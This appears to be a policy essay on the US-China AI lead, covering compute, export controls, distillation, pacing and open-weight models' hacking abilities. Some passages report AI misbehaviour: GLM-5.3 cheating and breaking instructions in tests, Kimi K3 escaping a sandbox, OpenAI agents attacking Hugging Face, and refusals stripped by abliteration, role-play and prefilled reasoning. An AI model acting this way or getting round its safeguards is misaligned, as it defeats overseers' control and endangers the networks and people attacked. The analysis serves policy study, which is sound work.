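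Kimi K3 was a smaller surprise than DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot made it available on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua on Guangming Online, called it the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot attributed part of the result to training methods that raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent despite limited hardware.

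From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese score rose by about 10 points a year. At that rate, the best Chinese model in mid-July 2026 would have scored about 155. Kimi K3 scored 2 points more, and its confidence interval includes the expected figure. The trend starts from an unusually strong model, which makes it look slower than it probably was, so Kimi K3's score may have been even less surprising. A planner who had extended the trend and allowed for an error of a few months would have been ready for Kimi K3.

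The same planner would not have been ready for another jump like DeepSeek-R1's. That model scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days earlier. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best American model. If Moonshot had followed it with another 6.6-point improvement before an American company released anything better, a Chinese model would have had the top score.

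## What widens, narrows or reverses a lead

A leader with more chips can train bigger models and test more ideas. A follower can narrow the lead by renting chips abroad, training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation) or stealing the models. A leader can also lose ground by stopping to fix a problem. AI systems that do research could speed up any of these changes. In late 2026, the US government restricted Chinese companies' rental of American chips in other countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their models much harder to distill.

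### Chips and export controls

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimated that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, as ChinaTalk reported in December 2026.

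Each extra month of lead requires multiplying the advantage, so it takes more chips than the month before. If the relationship is regular, a developer with R times its rival's compute should be ahead by

lead in months ≈ 13 × log R / log 16.

Doubling the ratio adds 3.25 months, and halving it subtracts the same amount. These figures are rough because the whole scale is based on a single estimate.

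Government policy can change the compute ratio a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If those ratios lasted, the formula would give leads of 16, 11 and 3 months. The post also estimated that the American safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would shorten the lead by three days at most. A much stricter law would shorten it more, but chip sales are a far bigger threat to the lead.

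China needs those chips because it makes so few of its own. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million gaming cards in 2026 that fell just under the export limits. They smuggle others, but they mostly rent them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented there could have taken months.

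The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, tried to close this route in November 2026 with a rule that it said would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. The threshold roughly equals 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the rule can also cover chips installed earlier. Some operators that already provide this computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

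The first reported effects are delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story, reported that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until 2027. Moonshot expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all the chips it rents abroad. That could delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

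Slower releases alone would increase the average lag. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If each major model starts three months behind and its successor comes six months later, the company is six months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average rises to nine months. Smaller updates and releases from other Chinese developers would reduce that figure. The accounts also come from anonymous sources. A late model may also have ordinary technical problems.

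The rule has a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously said its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. A court might decide that BIS needed that bill to issue the rule. The government was also divided over whether to issue it. Meanwhile, Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, where American officials will have to find out who the real customers are.

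Chinese chips could eventually make export controls matter less, though probably not soon. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion operations a second in the simplest number format it supports, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei is also short of memory, and only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026 used memory made in China.

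Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the American lead to grow in the near term, but he also expected the move to domestic chips to make Chinese developers less vulnerable later. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China's main chipmaker would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. It is therefore safer to assume a Chinese chip shortage in a plan for those years than in a plan for the 2030s.

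### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, claims that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, deterred distillation and promoted American AI abroad. China then does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has failed to act, and Chinese developers are close behind or nearly level.

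These are scenarios, and the paper doesn't calculate the lead. Its main assumption is that compute matters more than anything else, because developers also need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. It praises Chinese researchers but says their companies have stayed close only by evading chip controls and distilling American models.

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened access. On IFP's scale, that would give a lead of roughly 11 months, even with no distillation. A 12-month lead would take a ratio of 13, and a 24-month lead a ratio of about 170. The bottom of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range looks achievable, but the top depends on something beyond chips, such as American AI speeding up American research.

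Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, while its Chinese competitors offer cheaper ones that anyone can download. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. Anthropic has accepted some costs, since its new defences against distillation might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But those defences also protect its product, so its estimate of what such measures can achieve needs support from someone with less at stake.

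### Drafting

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to racing cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers use distillation, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, and pick up ideas from research posts and at parties.

Followers now gain more from training on a leader's outputs because developers have changed how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times reported that American companies now use more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful answers without using compute on the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test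 rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

ChinaTalk estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow. It added the observed gap of six to seven months, based mainly on Epoch AI's average, to what China gains from following. For that gain, it used IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month gap that compute alone would predict. ChinaTalk suspects the gain is larger, because IFP counted only distillation. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest.

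Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. His agreement is weak confirmation because he has written about AI policy for IFP.

The estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio. Parrack gives a leading American lab only 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. On IFP's scale, that would produce a lead of about six months, which is nearly the whole observed gap, so distillation would explain very little. The right ratio differs between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation would therefore explain more at small developers like those two than at a large one such as Alibaba.

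People also disagree about how much copying can do. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies are treating a widely accepted technique as theft.

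The American defences will test these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says this has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent.

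Followers already have some ways to copy a leader's models despite its protections. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, customers can often see its actions even if its reasoning is hidden, and a follower can check copied code by running it. If one leader protects its models, followers can also switch to the next best. Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta as well, according to a source in The Business Times.

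If drafting saves Chinese developers six months or more, they should fall further behind during 2027. The chip rule came at almost the same time, so a larger gap wouldn't show which measure caused it. Chan suggested one way to tell their effects apart. He expects losing distilled data to slow the smaller updates first, and losing rented chips to delay the big training runs behind flagship models. If the gap stays the same, both measures probably matter less than their supporters think.

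Copying alone can't put a follower in front. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told them that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude.

To overtake the leader, a follower needs an advance the leader doesn't have. On IFP's scale, a method that made every chip four times as useful would move a developer forward 6.5 months, about as long as China's whole lag. ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect such discoveries from developers with less compute, because American labs can run more experiments. That is a good argument about who will make the most discoveries, but a single advance would be enough to change the leader, and Chinese researchers have already invented techniques that American labs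 use. American developers would probably copy the new method within months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, so a Chinese lead might be short, though even a short lead could be important if it came when months mattered a great deal.

### If American developers slowed down

Slowing the leader may also slow a follower, since the follower depends partly on the leader. One of two policies ChinaTalk examined would limit what developers put into research, for example by capping their compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it.

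The table uses IFP's scale to show the lead that would eventually result if American developers used less compute and China's compute stayed the same.

| American compute compared with China's | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation closes half the gap | Lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (no cut) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (a cut of half) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
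| 4 times (a cut of three-quarters) | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

If American developers gave up half of their compute, they would lose between a quarter and a half of their lead. The third column is probably more accurate, because a follower has less to copy as it nears the leader.

Under the second policy, companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Capability still grows as fast inside the companies, so this isn't pacing. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay the same or grow, since Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods put China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, delaying releases by another six months would deprive Chinese developers of roughly six months of fresh material.

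Public scores would be misleading during such a delay. Suppose the Chinese lag is 6.5 months and American companies start holding their models six months longer before release. At first, the best public American model would be only two weeks ahead, and newspapers would report that China had caught up. A government that believed those reports might end the safety tests just as the delay was beginning to slow China down.

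ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without first reaching an agreement with China. MTS Live's *America First* made a similar argument in the summer of 2026 but called it speculation, and asked for a measure of how much American models contributed to each foreign model. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is an early attempt at such a measure, and the case for acting alone depends on how reliable that estimate is.

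### Nine times the compute

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would endanger American security. His case for pacing, which he calls preliminary, depends less on copying than on the nine-to-one American advantage in total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already made a version of this compute argument, putting the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent.

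He uses "pacing" to mean limiting research while continuing to put AI to work. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which it spends on research. A single American project could match that research with half a unit, leaving 8.5 units for other work, 17 times what China has left. If four American companies each matched the Chinese research separately, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still very large.

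His estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast is close to a square root:

research speed ≈ √(compute ratio).

Four times the compute would therefore double the speed, and nine times would triple it.

Parrack considers three objections and uses figures to show how serious each one is: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail during a slowdown, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

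If two Chinese developers of equal size joined forces, the American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and the lab would work only 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project. If four joined, the Chinese project would be slightly faster. The United States could respond by pooling its own companies' compute. According to Hindustan Times, the largest American technology companies each have more chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. But the President's power to force American companies together is contested. Pooling would also be difficult in practice for China, because its developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

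A failure of export controls would be worse. If China's compute quadrupled while America's stayed the same, America would have 2.25 times as much compute as China instead of 9 times as much, and the leading Chinese lab would have slightly more than the leading American one. A country that slows down therefore needs effective export controls even more than one that races.

### Stolen models

Theft could remove a lead overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading labs aren't on course to withstand attempts by a determined government. Aschenbrenner gave a similar warning earlier in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

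A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model but no extra chips. With a ninth of the compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies. It would also have to develop the next model itself, unless it had stolen the training methods too.

If a theft erased the American developer's lead and it then worked 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese developer, it would need about 13 months to rebuild a six-month lead. That estimate is optimistic because it ignores drafting, in which a follower moves faster by learning from the leader's work. If the Chinese developer could match the American pace after the theft, the American developer would not regain its lead. Better security before a theft is therefore worth much more than extra speed afterwards.

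### Pauses and accidents

A company that pauses training or delays a release gives competitors time to win its customers, investors and best researchers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests on Astra, its new model. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that outside testers told the company they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

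Parrack estimates that OpenAI's setbacks delayed it by weeks to months. In late November, Tom's Hardware ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI still ahead of every Chinese developer. The pauses may have helped Anthropic, but the lead had often passed between American companies before any of them paused. The pauses had no visible effect on the American lead over other countries, since the other American developers kept working.

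A company can also lose its lead because its own government steps in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline by 12 June, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that worries about a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted the order. Epoch's index lists Anthropic as the leader from the day of the release, so for part of that time the listed leader's best model was unavailable to customers.

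Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models is more like ChinaTalk's second policy. Other companies may overtake Anthropic in public rankings while its unreleased models remain ahead. Chinese developers can't learn from new Claude models, but they can still learn from Google's and Meta's.

If an accident were serious enough to stop every American developer, nobody in the country would be left to keep the lead. Suppose the United States came out of such a halt three months behind China. If its developers then worked 1.9 times as fast as China's, they would catch up in a little over three months. At that point, the country would still have its nine-to-one advantage in AI workers. This is reassuring if research speed depends mainly on chips, but much less so if the country in front also has better AI researchers.

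### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic expects a compute advantage to grow, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models, and those models then help build the next ones. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but say it is unclear how much this will speed up progress in AI capabilities.

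Suppose the speed of AI research doubles every six months, and a follower makes the same progress as the leader three months later.

| Time from the start | Speed of the leader's research | What the three-month lag is worth, at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 | 2.5 months of progress |
| 12 months | 4 | 10 months of progress |
| 24 months | 16 | 41 months of progress |

The follower is always three months behind, but the difference between the two systems grows sixteenfold. If progress then levelled off, the follower would catch up three months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower, for example by breaking into its data centres or taking control of the supply of chips. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software flaws without human help. Anthropic warns that if a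 Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. An intruder could remain there long after the other side had caught up.

Followers that copy a leader's models could also use AI to speed up their own research. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers are locking in gains from American models just as AI becomes useful for research. One of these developers, MiniMax, says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A follower that has copied a model good enough at AI research may be able to keep advancing by itself, even if the leader later cuts off access.

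Pauses also set a leader back further as progress speeds up. A leader three months ahead that stops for four months ends up a month behind. It could make up that month fairly easily at the starting pace, but at 16 times that pace, being a month behind means at least 16 months of ordinary progress, and the new leader is getting faster.

A developer that finds a serious fault late faces a difficult choice. It can keep using the faulty system for research, but the system may build its faults into its successors, and people will have less and less time to examine each one. Or it can go back to an older model, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* when it gives up a 70-fold research speed-up for a 20-fold one. A rival with a system as good as the abandoned one would do research 3.5 times as fast on the same chips. By Parrack's square-root estimate, the careful developer would need about 12 times the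 rival's compute to keep pace. A year earlier, when people still did most of the research, it could have gone back to an older model and lost only a few weeks.

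## When the crisis starts in a downloadable model or at a trailing developer

A model that can break into a hospital's network and shut down the equipment is dangerous even if another company has a better model. The first model with such an ability will probably belong to a leading developer, which can choose its users and monitor what they do. The crisis may come months later, when a trailing developer builds a model with the same ability and lets anyone download it, or loses control of it.

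A model's lead over others still matters for some dangers. An AI system that tried to seize much of the world's computing power would have to get past other AI systems, so the strongest one would have the best chance. But a criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital only needs a model that can beat the hospital's defences.

Trailing developers may also take fewer precautions. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. But American developers also had serious failures in 2026, so the trailing developer isn't always more careless.

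### Months of warning

When a closed model shows a new ability, open-weight models will probably have it some months later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this gap "preparation time" because defenders can use it to fix their systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

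The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do.

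A planner can forecast when open models will gain an ability by adding this lag to the date when a closed model first shows it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that it could build complete exploits unaided in April 2026, so the forecast for open models is August to November. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this was a hard test of the method.

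| Open-weight model | Weights public in 2026 | Evidence of hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July | Better than GLM-5.2, but took full control of a program in none of Anthropic's harder tasks |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | End of August | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November | Scored 74.7 on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own tests, against 54.4 for GLM-5.3 |

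The figures for GLM-5.3 come from Anthropic's tests on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance. On the harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

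The first open-weight model with roughly this skill therefore arrived four to five months after Mythos Preview, near the early end of the forecast. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. It was written for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning about open models, but it could also cite the US government's testers, who had ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

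Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its test of long attacks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. But the best closed models were still clearly better at continuing a long operation after setbacks. Epoch AI's broader cyber index also put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For an attack that needs no human help, the later part of the August-to-November range is probably the better guide.

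Defenders can't use all of this lag, because their preparation starts only when they find out about the new ability. Measured from the day the leading developer finishes its model,

usable warning = time until an open-weight model matches it − time until defenders get access.

If an open-weight model takes seven months to catch up and the leader keeps its own model secret for the first three, defenders have four months left to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Holding back a model may also delay followers, but the extra months don't help defenders unless the company shares the model with them or at least tells them what it can do.

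Attackers may also prefer a follower's model to a better one because it is much cheaper. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. On America's position in AI more broadly, Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks the country's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative (Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*).

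If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, 71 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would do worse, because they share the same weaknesses and a well-run company would notice dozens of failed break-ins, whereas nobody defends AISI's simulated networks. Still, a model that usually fails can be useful to an attacker with thousands of possible victims.

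### What Z.ai and Moonshot did before publishing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release.

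Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring, and can remove most of the refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this with abliteration, a technique that alters the weights to suppress refusals. The altered model refused only 6 percent of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware. Without altering the weights, the researchers got around the refusals 64 percent of the time by having the model play an attacking agent, and 92 percent by writing the start of its reasoning for it.

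Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model solved 81 percent of the problems in Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

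The model kept nearly nine-tenths of its score, which suggests that most of its hacking ability comes from being good at programming. The loss hardly matters to an attacker who can choose between targets, because someone who tries three unrelated flaws, with an 81 percent chance of success on each, will fail at all three less than 1 percent of the time. The new model also did better on the test than the one it replaced.

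Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own results, it met that aim. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's table of scores, in which a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same internal test. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the filtering. On ExploitBench, a separate test, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100.

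If every open-weight developer made and kept the same promise, somebody else would always reach a dangerous level of hacking skill first, and defenders could get some warning. But the promise requires no minimum delay, so Moonshot could match the best closed model a week after that model's release and still keep its promise.

The filtering seems to have done little harm to the performance of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The model scored 65.7 on a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 66.4 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so other developers could probably filter their training data too without losing many customers. Restoring what was filtered out may also be harder than removing a model's refusals, because an attacker would have to assemble suitable training material and pay for the training.

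Beijing might eventually require something similar. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. If officials treated publishing weights as an export, they could stop a release before anyone downloaded the model.

### Where the incidents of 2026 began

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is the clearest test of a plan built around one company. Epoch AI's July and September scores differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead at the time, so a planner who had made arrangements only with the leader might well have chosen the wrong company. The response to a serious attack shouldn't depend on such a close ranking.

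Hugging Face wasn't a party to OpenAI's safety rules and had to investigate its own break-in. According to Axios, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the company's requests for help, so it instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from a trailing Chinese developer.

Other incidents in 2026 began at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and at a testing contractor that several developers share. An arrangement with one company would have covered only that company's incidents. An arrangement with all four companies would have covered far more, which supports planning with a group of large American developers. It would still not have covered the contractor unless the companies had put the same duties in their contracts with it.

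None of these companies was involved in the Kimi K3 incident. During a security test in Britain, the model used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) says that no direct harm followed. The testers were the ones who could have prevented the incident, because Moonshot, the model's developer in Beijing, no longer controlled where it ran.

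Axios also reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agreement with a leading American company would have helped little in that case unless the agents were using that company's model.

These cases are a biased sample. Large American companies test their models heavily and have outside evaluators, so the public is more likely to hear about their failures than about a criminal running a downloaded model in private. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that nobody had used the model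 in an attack, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### One dangerous model in three places

Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into company networks, destroy data and move on to the next victim without human help. The response has the same four steps wherever this happens, but much less of it can be carried out if the model's weights are public.

| Step | Leading US company | Second-rank US company | Open-weight release |
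|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Company staff, perhaps months before release | Company staff, perhaps with fewer outside evaluators | Independent testers or victims |
| Attribute | Company records | Company records | A hosting company's records, if the attacker used one |
| Compel | Orders to the company under American law | Orders to the company under American law | Orders to individual hosts and users, where the law reaches them |
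| Contain | Switch off the model and close accounts | Switch off the model and close accounts | Patch targets and shut down the copies that investigators find |

At the leading company, the staff who discover the problem can stop the model before anyone outside has used it. Officials know whom to call, and the company can read the model's records to see whether it has already attacked anyone. But nobody has a stronger model, so if this one has copied itself to other computers, defenders have to use weaker tools against the most capable attacker yet.

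A trailing American company is subject to the same laws as the leader if it is above their size thresholds, so officials can still order it to act. The voluntary parts of the plan are more likely to be missing. The company may not have agreed to government testing, and its managers may fear that a long pause would leave them unable to compete. But the leader has probably had a model with similar capabilities for some time. Defenders may already have used that model to fix the most obvious flaws, and the leader can lend the model and its experts to the investigation. A plan written for the leader can therefore be extended to this company fairly easily if someone makes the agreements beforehand.

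The last good chance to stop an open-weight model comes before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service 11 days before it released the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. During a gap like this, outside testers can examine the model and ask the developer to delay releasing the weights, but they can't force it to.

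Government testers have shown that they can publish an assessment before a model's weights are released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the release of its weights. The American assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, about three weeks after the model became available to download. That was too late to change the release, though the assessment could still help defenders judge the danger.

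Once the weights are public, even a government with full power over Z.ai could only stop the company itself from distributing more copies. Other groups then become more important: the people who maintain vulnerable software, the platforms that host models, the companies that rent out chips, and the developers who can give defenders better tools.

Patching works against every copy of the model, including those that nobody can find. Its weakness is speed. If organisations install a share m of their missing updates each month, the share still missing after t months is

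(1 − m)ᵗ.

If 30 percent of the remaining updates are installed each month, 24 percent are still missing after four months and 8 percent after seven. The UK estimates of the lag differ by three months, and that much extra time would cut the number of exposed systems by about two-thirds. These rates are illustrative, and many hospitals and factories have old equipment that they can't update at all.

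Publishing a patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. The model combined that flaw with another known one to produce a working exploit for one type of computer. Kumari reported that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. A company that takes a month to install updates is therefore exposed for almost all of that time. Automatic updates would help more than a longer warning followed by slow patching.

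Hosting platforms can remove a dangerous model from their download pages, although people who already have the files can pass them on. Platforms have more control when customers run the model on their servers, because they can screen requests, keep records and close accounts. These controls are useful for the largest models because few criminals own enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in compressed form, according to IT之家, so holding them in memory takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

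Moonshot's licence creates another way to influence hosts. A company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and bills more than $20 million a year has to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could make monitoring a condition of that agreement. Z.ai gave up this option with GLM-5.3-Flash, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it released under the MIT licence. That licence allows almost any use. Large hosting companies would follow the terms of either licence, although criminals would ignore them.

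An attacker can avoid the screening by renting bare chips instead of a hosted model. Chip providers could check their customers' identities and cut off those linked to an attack, but existing rules were not designed to catch such attackers. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access applies to Chinese companies that rent roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power, enough to hold about 40 copies of K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three H100s if compressed in the same way. Chip controls might therefore prevent an attack that uses thousands of copies, but they wouldn't stop a small group from running a single copy.

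Developers with better models can give defenders an advantage, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but trailing developers can help too. Axios reported that Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws and that it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Open-source projects often have only a few volunteers, so this free help could protect many users.

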